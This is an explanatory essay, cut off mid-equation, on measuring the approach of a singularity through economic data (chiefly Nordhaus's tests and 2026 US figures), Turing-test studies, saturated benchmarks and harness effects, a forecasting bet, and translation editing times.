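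Item-response theory provides one reason to prefer the original scale. In its simplest form, a given gain in score multiplies the odds of solving any question by the same factor, so a steady rise in score is exponential growth in the odds of success. The break in 2024 is therefore not just a result of the choice of units, but the odds of passing benchmarks are still not an amount of intelligence. A better test for runaway growth would use a quantity with a natural zero and a countable unit, such as dollars, hours or experiments.

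### How long it takes to notice

In a runaway, the growth rate itself rises, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant. People can measure that rise before the date when the curve would reach infinity, though measuring it takes time, which is the main difficulty. Seth told Live Science that a singularity will be visible only in hindsight, because any point on an exponential curve looks critical. He is right that this impression is not evidence, since someone on the same curve a century earlier would have had it too. But his argument applies only to exponential growth, which has no special moment to detect.

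Suppose growth in a yearly series rises from 2% to 4%, and random variation typically moves each year's figure by 2 percentage points. The first year at the new rate is weak evidence of a change, because an ordinary good year at the old rate would look the same. Averaging over n years reduces the noise to 2/√n points. The average is two standard errors above the old rate when 2 = 2 × 2/√n, which gives n = 4. An observer would therefore recognize the change about four years after it began.

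Even four years is optimistic, because the average over those years will be below 4% about half the time, and the evidence will then be too weak to establish a change. The observer needs nine years for roughly a five-in-six chance of detecting the change. If the old rate is averaged over only 16 years, detection takes more than five years instead of four. Recessions and booms also last several years, so the noise averages out more slowly than the formula assumes.

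The delay depends much more on the size of the change. In general, n = (2 × noise/change)², so a change half as large takes four times as long to detect. A jump from 2% to 20%, however, would be nine standard errors above the old rate in the first year. Seth's claim therefore holds for a modest speed-up but not for a very large one, if someone is measuring a quantity that it affects.

Checking the data repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. An observer who recalculates the average every year for 20 years, and stops at the first result two standard errors from the old rate, will find a change in one direction or the other nearly a quarter of the time even if the underlying rate has not changed. To reduce this risk, the observer can decide beforehand when to look or require a larger difference.

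A true runaway leaves little time to detect it. If successive doublings take 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, and so on, the formula reaches infinity in year 16. The third doubling, the earliest that can distinguish a runaway from Kendiukhov's counterexample, ends in year 14, only two years before that.

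## Testing for a singularity in economic data

Economic output has a natural unit, which an index of AI benchmarks lacks. If machines were transforming human life, output should sooner or later grow much faster than it does now. In the fullest attempt to test for this, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus ran seven tests on American data. Five were negative, and the two positive ones implied that the singularity was about a century away. Official figures for 2026 show much the same pattern, although workers now receive the smallest share of output on record.

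### How cheap computing could lift a whole economy

Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2012. Cheaper computing does not necessarily speed up growth in the rest of the economy, because people still need physical goods such as food and bricks. The effect depends on how easily information can replace labour and materials, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use 1.25% more computing relative to labour when its price relative to labour falls by 1%.

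When the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs is above one, firms spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, so the fastest-improving input matters more. When it is below one, that share shrinks and slowly improving sectors limit the economy's growth. This resembles Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, who noticed that musicians can't play a quartet any faster than their predecessors did.

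Small differences in elasticity have very large effects. Suppose information capital, such as computers and software, starts with a 30% share of income and then becomes a million times more productive while the amount of labour stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 63 |
| 1.25 | About 4,800 |

In the first case, output could not rise much further even if computing were free, because every product would still need labour.

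### The simulation and the 20% threshold

In Nordhaus's simulation, the number of workers stays constant, capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth is unremarkable for decades, then becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising by 200% a year even though workers' share of income is shrinking towards zero, because total income is growing so fast.

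The acceleration comes from capital that helps to produce more capital. Once capital receives nearly all income, the growth rate of output is

g = h + s·Y/K

where h is the rate at which capital improves (10% here), s is the share of output that people invest, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. Y/K itself grows at the rate h, so the growth rate keeps rising. But output never becomes infinite at a finite date, because its doubling times shrink in the same way as in Kendiukhov's counterexample.

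Nordhaus has no date at which output becomes infinite, so he defines the singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year. In his simulation this happens when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. The 20% threshold is a round number, but it suits the world as a whole, whose output now grows by about 3% a year. It would be a poor test for a small country, which can grow by more than 20% in a year by striking oil.

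### Seven tests

An economy on the simulated path should show several other changes before growth reaches 20%. The table lists these predicted changes and what Nordhaus found.

| Quantity | Prediction | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Moves towards goods whose prices fall fastest | Moved slightly away from them, 1929–2012 | Negative |
| Productivity | Grows faster and faster | Grew 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, slightly less after 1990 | Negative |
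| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rose about 0.47 points a year after 2000 | Positive, but 80% only around 2100 |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls faster and faster | Fell 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital per unit of output | Rises faster and faster | Fell 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2% a year in the same periods | Negative |
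| Information's share of the capital stock | Rises towards 100% | Rose from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Real wages | Grow faster and faster | Grew 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in 1990–2000 and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

The consumer test uses up to 90 categories of spending, including housing and food eaten on the farm. Over the whole period, people spent a shrinking share of their money on the things that got cheaper fastest, which slowed growth in consumption by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. There was a hint of the opposite after 1990, but it could easily have been due to chance.

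Productivity here means multifactor productivity, the growth in output that growth in labour and capital can't explain. Nordhaus calls a rise in productivity the central prediction but a weak test for a singularity, since many other things can cause it.

Capital received about 41% of American income in 2013. If its share rose by 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80% in 2096. Nordhaus rounds this to 2100 and allows 20 years either way, depending on which years he uses to estimate the trend. But the range should be much wider, because the share had risen by only about 0.2 points a year since 1990. At that rate it would reach 80% in about 2210.

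A more serious problem with counting this test as positive is that capital's share rose while capital, adjusted for quality, fell relative to output, as the table shows. In the model, the share can rise only if the ratio of capital to output rises. For the share to go from 41% to 80% at an elasticity of 1.25, that ratio would have to rise about 28-fold. Something other than the model's mechanism must therefore have raised capital's share, and Nordhaus mentions that other economists suspect housing and measurement errors.

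The table's figures for information's share of the capital stock combine information-processing equipment with intellectual property such as software and research. If this combined share keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will reach 80% in about 2150. But the share of equipment alone fell after 1990, from 4.5% to 3.7%.

### What changed by 2021

In a revision of the paper, Nordhaus (2017) dropped the tests of capital prices and wages. He also took consumer spending off the main list, because he had concluded that consumers' choices alone could never produce a singularity. Even if people spent all their money on information, consumption would grow only as fast as the information sector.

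Nordhaus added a direct test of the elasticity and a test for hidden productivity. In the 2017 revision, three of the six tests were negative, one was ambiguous and two were weakly positive, and the conclusion did not change. The published article, Nordhaus (2021), has the same six tests, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*.

The result for the elasticity, on which the whole mechanism depends, is ambiguous. Nordhaus cites one estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing and another of about 1.25 from worldwide data. His own estimate for 1948–2014 is 1.08 if technology improves labour and capital equally, but 0.66 if he allows it to favour one of them steadily. The true value could therefore be on either side of one. It could also change. Past data come from firms that could replace a bookkeeper with a spreadsheet but not her manager, so the data are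 weak evidence of how easily firms will substitute AI for both.

Some of the evidence in Nordhaus (2021) is older than the publication date suggests. The article's published data files include a capital-stock spreadsheet last saved in June 2014, so most of its capital data predate ChatGPT by at least eight years.

### The figures for 2026

US output per hour worked, excluding farming and government, rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The agency's headline figure, 3.6%, is one quarter's growth converted to an annual rate. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). At the recent rate, output per hour would double in 32 years instead of 47, which is a valuable improvement but far from runaway growth.

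Output per hour can also rise just because firms buy more machines, which is why Nordhaus used multifactor productivity. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which tracks both measures, reported in July that neither showed a break from recent levels.

Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, leaving 47.0% for everything else. If that 47.0% is comparable with Nordhaus's figure of 41% for capital in 2013, capital's share has risen by 6 points in 13 years, almost exactly as his extrapolation predicted, and would still reach 80% in the 2090s. Labour's share was 53.8% at the end of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and if it kept falling as fast as it has since then, capital's share would reach 80% by about 2057. But three quarters are too few to establish a faster trend, especially since the latest figure is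 preliminary.

Pay does not fit the simulation, in which pay rises ever faster even as workers' share of income falls. Hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, after falling 0.1% in the year to the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). These figures show no sign of acceleration, though they aren't strictly comparable with those of Nordhaus, who adjusted pay for the prices of everything businesses produce. Workers' share fell in 2026 because their pay lagged behind their output. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a jobs website, pointed out in August that workers had been producing more all year without a proportional gain in real pay.

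### What "strong evidence" means

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators, three of them from Nordhaus's list. In July 2026 it rated two of the 12 as strong evidence of an economic transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall. The two it rated strong were capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research.

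The Lab fits a trend to each indicator up to 2019, then simulates the values the indicator might have taken if the trend had stopped in 2010. A recent value above 95% of the simulated ones counts as strong evidence, and one above 80% counts as mild. An indicator that has risen steadily for decades can therefore score "strong" by continuing to rise at the same speed. According to the Lab's notes, both of the strong indicators have done this. Their scores show that these shares are higher than they were in 2010, but not that anything has accelerated.

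With 12 indicators, some alarms should also occur by chance. If every trend had stopped in 2010, about 2.4 of the 12 would score mild or strong at any given time. Six actually did, which is more than chance would usually produce if the indicators were independent. However, several of them measure related kinds of investment.

### The building boom

Technology companies are filling data centres with chips, and this spending can change the results of several tests whether or not the chips ever transform the economy. For example, if information capital makes up $10 of every $100 of capital and companies add $2 of servers, its share rises to 11.8% as soon as the servers arrive, before they have produced anything useful.

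According to Stanford's figures, information equipment has only recently regained the share of business equipment that it had in the early 2000s, after the dot-com boom. A singularity test based on that share would have given a false alarm then.

A data centre also counts as output in the year builders put it up. If data-centre construction grows from 1% to 2% of output in a year, it adds up to one percentage point to that year's growth, minus whatever the builders import. If it then stays at 2%, it adds nothing to growth. After that, only the services people get from the finished buildings can raise output.

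Capital's share can also rise without making owners any richer, because official figures count the money set aside to replace worn-out buildings and equipment as capital income. Replacing a $100 building that lasts 40 years takes $2.50 a year, while replacing $100 of servers that last five years takes $20 a year. If companies switch from buildings to servers, capital's share can therefore rise.

The boom in data centre construction is weak evidence for a singularity. People would probably build many data centres in the run-up to one, but investors would also build them if they expected AI to be merely very profitable, so the likelihood ratio can't be high. Multifactor productivity is a better test because building a server doesn't raise it unless the economy gets more output from the same labour and capital.

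### Slow and fast takeoffs

Under Paul Christiano's criterion, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. It is fast if the first one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling has ended.

Output must grow about 19% a year to double in four years, and 100% to double in one. At today's growth rate of 3%, it takes about 23 years to double.

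Suppose growth in successive years is 3%, 8%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 50% and 100%. Output more than doubles over the four years when growth rises from 15% to 30%, so this takeoff is slow, although most people would not describe it that way. If growth is instead 3%, 3%, 3%, 10% and 100%, output rises by only 20% in the four years before it doubles, so the takeoff is fast.

Nordhaus's threshold of 20% annual growth is almost the same as Christiano's four-year doubling, so reaching it would warn of faster growth to come only if the takeoff is slow. There is plenty of warning in the simulation, because the growth rate itself rises by about 10% a year in the late stages and takes more than a decade to go from 19% to 100%.

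The criterion can't date a takeoff while it is happening. After a four-year doubling, nobody would know whether a one-year doubling was coming or whether growth was about to level off. The criterion should also require output to exceed its previous peak, because otherwise an economy that lost half its output in a war and rebuilt in four years would count as having doubled.

### Is the model right?

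In a blog post titled *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that Nordhaus's model fits the data badly. He notes that four of its six predictions about production have the wrong sign, and says the best estimates of the elasticity are below one. He praises Nordhaus's paper for setting a standard, but says the model is far from the only possible one and asks whether anyone can find a simple singularity model that fits the data better.

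These failures weaken the tests as well as the model, because if a singularity would not follow Nordhaus's path, an economy that isn't on that path could still be heading for one. A participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* also objects that Nordhaus uses a small amount of short-term data and a model that makes very strong assumptions about technological change.

Economists disagree about which way some indicators should move. Nordhaus expects the ratio of capital to output to rise as a singularity approaches. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab left this test out because better machines would eventually produce more output per unit of capital, which would lower the ratio. Nordhaus's own equation for the late stage also implies a falling ratio if capital isn't adjusted for quality.

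Nordhaus writes that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. The Lab expects them to rise, because capital would become more productive and people who expected to be much richer would have less reason to save. It counts today's rates as mild evidence for a transformation, but under Nordhaus's prediction they would be slight evidence against one. Interest rates shouldn't be used as a marker until researchers establish whether a singularity would raise or lower them.

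Output growth avoids most of these problems. Whatever the mechanism, 20% growth for several years would be very hard to explain as gradual change.

### Free goods

Hal Varian, then chief economist at Google, argued that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. A map on a phone may replace one that people used to buy, but it is free, so it adds nothing to measured output.

Nordhaus replied that businesses buy about three-quarters of information technology. If a free service helps an airline use its planes better, for example, the gain shows up in the airline's output. The 2017 revision tests this by looking for rapid productivity growth in other industries, and finds none on a broad scale. The one clear exception was computers and electronics, where productivity grew 8% a year between 1987 and 2014.

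For consumers, Nordhaus supposed that statisticians miss 10 percentage points of annual growth in products that make up 2.5% of the economy. He concluded that this hides 0.025 points of overall growth a year, but the two figures multiply to 0.25. He also valued the free time people spend on the internet at about $135 billion in 2015. He assumed that 245 million adults were online for an hour and a half a day, that a third of that time was for personal use, and that they gained $9 an hour from it. These assumptions give about $400 billion, which would have added roughly 0.1 points a year to growth since 1995, not the 0.04 he reports.

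Together, even the corrected figures come to only about a third of a percentage point a year. That matters when testing whether productivity growth has risen from 1.5% to 2.2%, but it is too small to mask a singularity. If true growth were 20% and measured growth only 3%, someone with an income of $50,000 would have to receive new free services worth about $8,500 in the first year, and still more in each year after that. AI chatbots may be worth much more than people pay for them, but probably not that much more.

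### Could output be the last thing to move?

An early reader of Nordhaus's paper pointed out that businesses took decades to reorganise themselves around steam and electricity. Nordhaus answered that a singularity would be different because machines would replace human intelligence instead of multiplying it. For example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite.

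The answer explains why the eventual effect could be larger, but not why it would come sooner. Regulators would still have to trust a pilotless airliner enough to certify it. A laboratory could discover a thousand promising drugs in a week and then wait years for trials.

Whether economic output is a timely marker depends on what "singularity" means. If it means a transformation of human affairs, a delay before output rises is a delay in the singularity itself. If it means an intelligence explosion, that could happen inside a few laboratories long before it appeared in national accounts, and output would be a lagging marker.

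Normal economic growth is good evidence against a singularity that began years ago, but very weak evidence against a recent one, which may not have affected output yet. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% probability that an intelligence explosion began six months ago, and a 95% chance that output would still look normal if it had. Ordinary growth figures should then lower their estimate only to 19%. If the explosion supposedly began ten years ago, the chance that output would still look normal might be 10%, and the same figures should lower the estimate from 20% to about 2%.

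### Would full automation make growth explode?

Economists who take explosive growth seriously start from the fact that people can't be manufactured. A company that doubles its machines but not its workers usually gets less than twice the output. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, this limit would disappear. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes such an economy, in which output is proportional to capital. It would grow exponentially even without further inventions, and faster than exponentially if technical progress continued.

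For example, if every 100 dollars of machines produced 30 dollars of extra machines a year after replacing any that wore out, the economy would grow by 30% a year. That would pass Nordhaus's threshold even if no machine were cleverer than a person. If AI also sped up research, the growth rate could keep rising, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

The main argument against explosive growth is that some necessary work will stay slow. Nordhaus says AI would have to cover all human activities, including laying hands on patients, reading bedtime stories and choosing presidential candidates. If people insist on human nurses and judges, spending will shift towards their work as everything else gets cheaper, and that work will limit how fast the economy grows. This is the strongest objection because even an activity that is a small part of the economy today can hold growth back.

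In a 2016 model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, machines take over old tasks while innovation creates new ones that people do better, so growth can stay steady forever. Nordhaus objects that superintelligent machines would also do the work of automating tasks, so new tasks would no longer appear faster than machines could automate them. His objection seems right if such machines exist, but the model may describe the years before they arrive well.

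Physical limits might also stop an explosion. Nordhaus doubts that energy would do so soon, since the energy needed for a given amount of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the 1940s. The energy needed to make steel and concrete has fallen far less.

Most economists in a survey reported by Indeed Hiring Lab expect AI to raise labour productivity moderately or substantially. This forecast of better growth is compatible with gradual change.

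The Stanford tracker includes a more direct test of the argument for an explosion. The Lab traces how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to the owners of capital and how much to workers, across the whole supply chain. If machines could make more machines without human labour, the owners of capital would receive the whole dollar. As of July 2026, their share of electronics spending was flat or slightly falling.

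## Testing whether machines have passed human ability

A superintelligence is defined as a machine far better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. AI systems now far outperform the best humans on some tests, but such breadth is much harder to establish. The Turing test, the most famous test of machine intelligence, doesn't test for breadth or for a large margin over the best humans.

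### The Turing test

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden participants, a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if interrogators can't do so reliably. Turing also predicted that by about 2000 the average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate prediction, although people often treat the 70% figure as the pass mark.

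Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran a three-party Turing test with nearly 500 people. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, interrogators who had five minutes picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73% of the time. That result depended on a prompt telling the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without that character, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of the time. Dolan's (2026) *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* reports a replication in which interrogators had 15 minutes and GPT-5 still won 59% of its games.

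Other versions of the test give mixed results. Researchers in Finland expected their language and culture to expose the machine, but judges identified it correctly in only 17 of 36 games, according to *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026). The model passed, although 36 games are too few to distinguish guessing from 60% accuracy. Speech is harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people listening to recorded dialogues classified about 73% of them correctly.

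Anil Seth told Live Science that the Turing test is "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". The San Diego results give him some support, because on a test of intelligence GPT-4o shouldn't score about the same as ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. Interrogators picked ELIZA as the human 23% of the time and GPT-4o, when it had no character to play, 21% of the time.

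In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tested the objection more directly. A judge can fail because the machine's text is indistinguishable from a person's, or because the judge misses the differences. The researchers showed more than 3,800 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. They also trained a simple statistical model to identify the source from features such as length, punctuation and typing errors. The statistical model was right 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% of the time for GPT-5, so the answers still contained most of the evidence needed to tell them apart.

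People made less and less use of it. On a scale where 0 means guessing, their sensitivity fell from between 1.1 and 1.4 against GPT-4 to between 0.3 and 0.8 against GPT-5. When GPT-5 judged the same pairs, it scored about 2. It may have been helped by recognising its own style, but GPT-4 did worse than chance when asked to tell the human's answers from its own. Seth's objection is therefore mostly right about this experiment, since a better judge could still detect what people missed.

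The test would be unsuitable for detecting superintelligence even with perfect judges. Interrogators in San Diego tended to believe a participant was human if it made typing errors or didn't know something. A machine that answered every question brilliantly would reveal that it was a machine, so a superintelligence could pass only by hiding its ability.

### Benchmark scores at the end of 2026

Benchmarks avoid the problem of gullible judges because each question has a checkable answer. Scores on several hard ones have risen extremely fast.

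| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2, prize competition | Unfamiliar visual puzzles | 24%, 2025 | 91%, December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Unfamiliar games without instructions | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 |

The FrontierMath figures come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). They aren't quite comparable, because Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 between measurements. GPT-6 Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had managed, and after 14 months Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them.

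The competition results come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which also reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special set-up. Two other well-known benchmarks remain unsaturated: Humanity's Last Exam, which has about 2,500 PhD-level questions, and OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer.

### What a harness is

A harness is the software around a model during a test. It passes the model each question or game screen, carries out the model's actions, and controls how much of the test so far remains available to the model. Changing the harness can affect the test result more than changing the model.

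In ARC-AGI-3, a system plays simple two-dimensional games and must work out the rules and the goal for itself. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In July 2026, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. This left GPT-5.6 Sol with only a list of moves and a few brief notes to go on. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise old material instead of dropping it, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

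ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, now reports both kinds of result. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its reasoning between actions. The model still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

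The gap makes it easy to exaggerate progress. The most widely shared comparison put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the Standard harness and Astra had not. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains this and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. With both models on the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that its software raised Claude Opus 5's score from an official 30.16% to nearly 100%. If that is right, much of the apparent difference in ability between Opus 5 and Astra was due to a difference in memory.

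Neither harness gives the true score. The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them all the same. The adapter is closer to how people use the product, and it arguably also gives a fairer comparison with people, since the human players kept their memories between moves. But ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but that isn't a typical person's score. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Using the adapter and its maximum reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. That is clearly better than ordinary performance, but the roughly 500 testers were members of the public not selected for skill at puzzles, so a claim of superintelligence would need a comparison with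 the best players.

### Used-up tests and moving bars

Once systems reach the maximum score on a benchmark, it can't show how far their abilities extend beyond the test, so it can't show that a machine is *far* better than anyone. If two systems each solved all 43 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, their scores would be identical, even if one of them could also prove the Riemann hypothesis.

A high benchmark score also cannot show breadth. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that it can learn small, turn-based games with fixed rules. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that saturating it would not prove AGI. In September it repeated that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, because the real world is far more open-ended. Developers also aim for well-known benchmarks, which makes the scores a less reliable measure of ability, as Goodhart's law predicts and as happened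 with chess.

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by demanding a new test each time a machine passes the old one, so that no result could change their minds. Seth acknowledges that the Turing test has been "a bit of a moving benchmark", because what it takes to convince people changes. He treats this as a fault in the test, but it may be partly the fault of people who keep changing their standards.

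Replacing a test that machines have passed is reasonable if the sceptic said beforehand that passing wouldn't be enough, and if passing still changes their opinion. ARC Prize meets both conditions. It had expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games, and it openly said this was wrong for the best systems. Anyone who took that gap as a reason to doubt AGI should now doubt it less.

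Even when a test is written down in advance, people can still disagree about whether it has been passed. In January 2026 the forecaster behind the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved a series of theorems, she decided that her prediction had clearly failed, but on closer inspection she found the case "a bit more ambiguous", as she writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

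### Ten tasks and a bet

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, set a much broader test. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists their ten tasks and groups them by the level of human ability they require.

| Task | Human level |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adult |
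| Read a new novel and answer questions about plot, character and motive | Ordinary adult |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Ordinary adult |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Expert |
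| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | The very best |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The very best |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | The very best |
| Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | The very best |

The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. For the proofs, the machine must succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which build on results already in formal libraries or close to them.

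Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needed about a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

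A panel chosen by mutual agreement will decide, and it can take months to do so. It will judge whether each task is feasible with modest resources, which the parties put at roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a task can count even if no company has attempted it. Ten unrelated programs would not qualify, although some tailoring is allowed. These terms address several problems, including that of a machine that, like Deep Blue, can do only one thing. Their weak point is the word "calibre", because the panel must decide what would deserve a Pulitzer.

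There seems to be no agreed running score, and claims for individual tasks come mostly from AI companies and are often indirect. The strongest case is for video games. Besides the ARC-AGI-3 results, OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. It is still unclear whether this extends to "almost any" game.

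For code, Jon Crowcroft told Live Science that OpenAI and Mark Handley of University College London had used AI agents to rewrite the software that moves data around OpenAI's data centres. That is serious programming, but Crowcroft didn't say the software was free of bugs, and experts directed the agents. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis bears on two tasks. The first is to translate other people's proofs, and the proof suggests only that AI can write checkable mathematics on an enormous scale. The second is to make a discovery of Nobel calibre, which the proof surely is, so the panel would have to decide how much of the work was Alpöge's.

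Only four of the ten tasks on Marcus and Brundage's list require AI to match the best human experts, although Live Science describes the whole list that way. AI can miss only two tasks, so it would still have to complete at least one of the three involving books, screenplays and discoveries. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. They would not establish superintelligence, because that requires far surpassing the best people and because the list leaves out all physical tasks.

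### "Time to edit"

The Italian translation company Translated has claimed to measure the approach of the singularity by "time to edit", the time a professional translator spends checking and correcting a machine's translation, divided by the number of words. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* uses more than two billion edits by 136,000 translators. The average fell from about 3.5 seconds a word in 2015 to 2 seconds by January 2023, according to TNW (2023).

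The time fell almost linearly, by about 0.2 seconds a year, and at that rate would reach 1 second around 2028. Translators take about that long to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes, so Translated (2022) calls this point the singularity, which it defines as the point at which AI equals human intelligence.

The data are better than those behind most markers because they come from a huge amount of paid work. Translated also says that the quality of the finished translations stayed about the same, so editors weren't just getting careless. But Translated leaves out every sentence that the translator didn't change, which would make its figure understate progress. Suppose a better machine cuts the number of sentences needing correction from 80 in 100 to 40, and those 40 still take 2 seconds a word. The published average wouldn't change, even though half the correcting work had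 disappeared. Phrase's *98*, an analysis by another translation-software company, found an improvement in that company's editing times once it counted the untouched segments.

Translated also excludes sentences that took more than 10 seconds a word, and uses only six European languages with plenty of training data. The translation software changed too, from two generations of Google's to Translated's own, so the line doesn't measure the improvement of any one system.

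Another reason for doubt is that the straight line can't continue indefinitely. Extended past 2028, it reaches zero around 2033, when a translator would need no time to check a word. *The path to signularity is not linear*, from the rival firm Logrus Global, argues that the line will flatten sooner, because each improvement is harder than the last.

Even if the trend continues until 2028, it would not show that a singularity had begun. Translated explains the steady decline by saying that each step towards human quality takes exponentially more resources, which the industry keeps supplying. Those are diminishing returns, the opposite of what an intelligence explosion requires. The scale also stops at parity with a human translator, so it could never show that a machine was far better than one. Finally, it covers only translation. Translated argues that translation requires an accurate model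 of the world and is therefore close to general intelligence, but a machine could translate a surgical manual perfectly and still be unable to plan an operation.

### Testing for superintelligence itself

In a direct test, the organisers would draw intellectual tasks at random from a long public list covering many occupations. The machine would compete against leading specialists on new problems, and judges would mark the work without knowing who had produced it. The organisers would also have to define "far better" beforehand, for example as judges preferring the machine's work nine times out of ten.

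If "practically every" means at least 95% of the list, the machine would have to win 59 randomly drawn tasks in a row to establish it with 95% confidence. If it lost one, it would need 92 wins out of 93. A machine that won ten out of ten could still lose on a quarter of the list. Even that estimate assumes the tasks were drawn at random, but Marcus and Brundage chose theirs by hand.

Drawing tasks at random matters because today's systems can fail at work that benchmarks leave out. Claude Fable 5.2 led a widely used ranking of general models in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That month Partly (2026), which sells AI for car repair, reported that the same model named the exact variant of only 4 cars in 20 when given each car's identification number and access to the web. Human experts got about 93% right on their first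 attempt. Partly chose a test that suits its own product, which also uses data licensed from manufacturers, so some of the gap may reflect access to information rather than intelligence. A fair test would give the model the same reference material as the experts.

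## Testing whether AI is speeding up its own development

Good's intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up AI research so much that each improvement leads to another at least as large. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks investigating the company and estimated in November 2026 that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It is harder to tell whether this feedback is strong enough to cause an explosion. The most careful calculation so far suggests that it isn't, but the shortfall is much smaller than the uncertainty in the figures used.

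### The condition for a runaway

In a standard model of innovation, the quality of AI, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·R^λ

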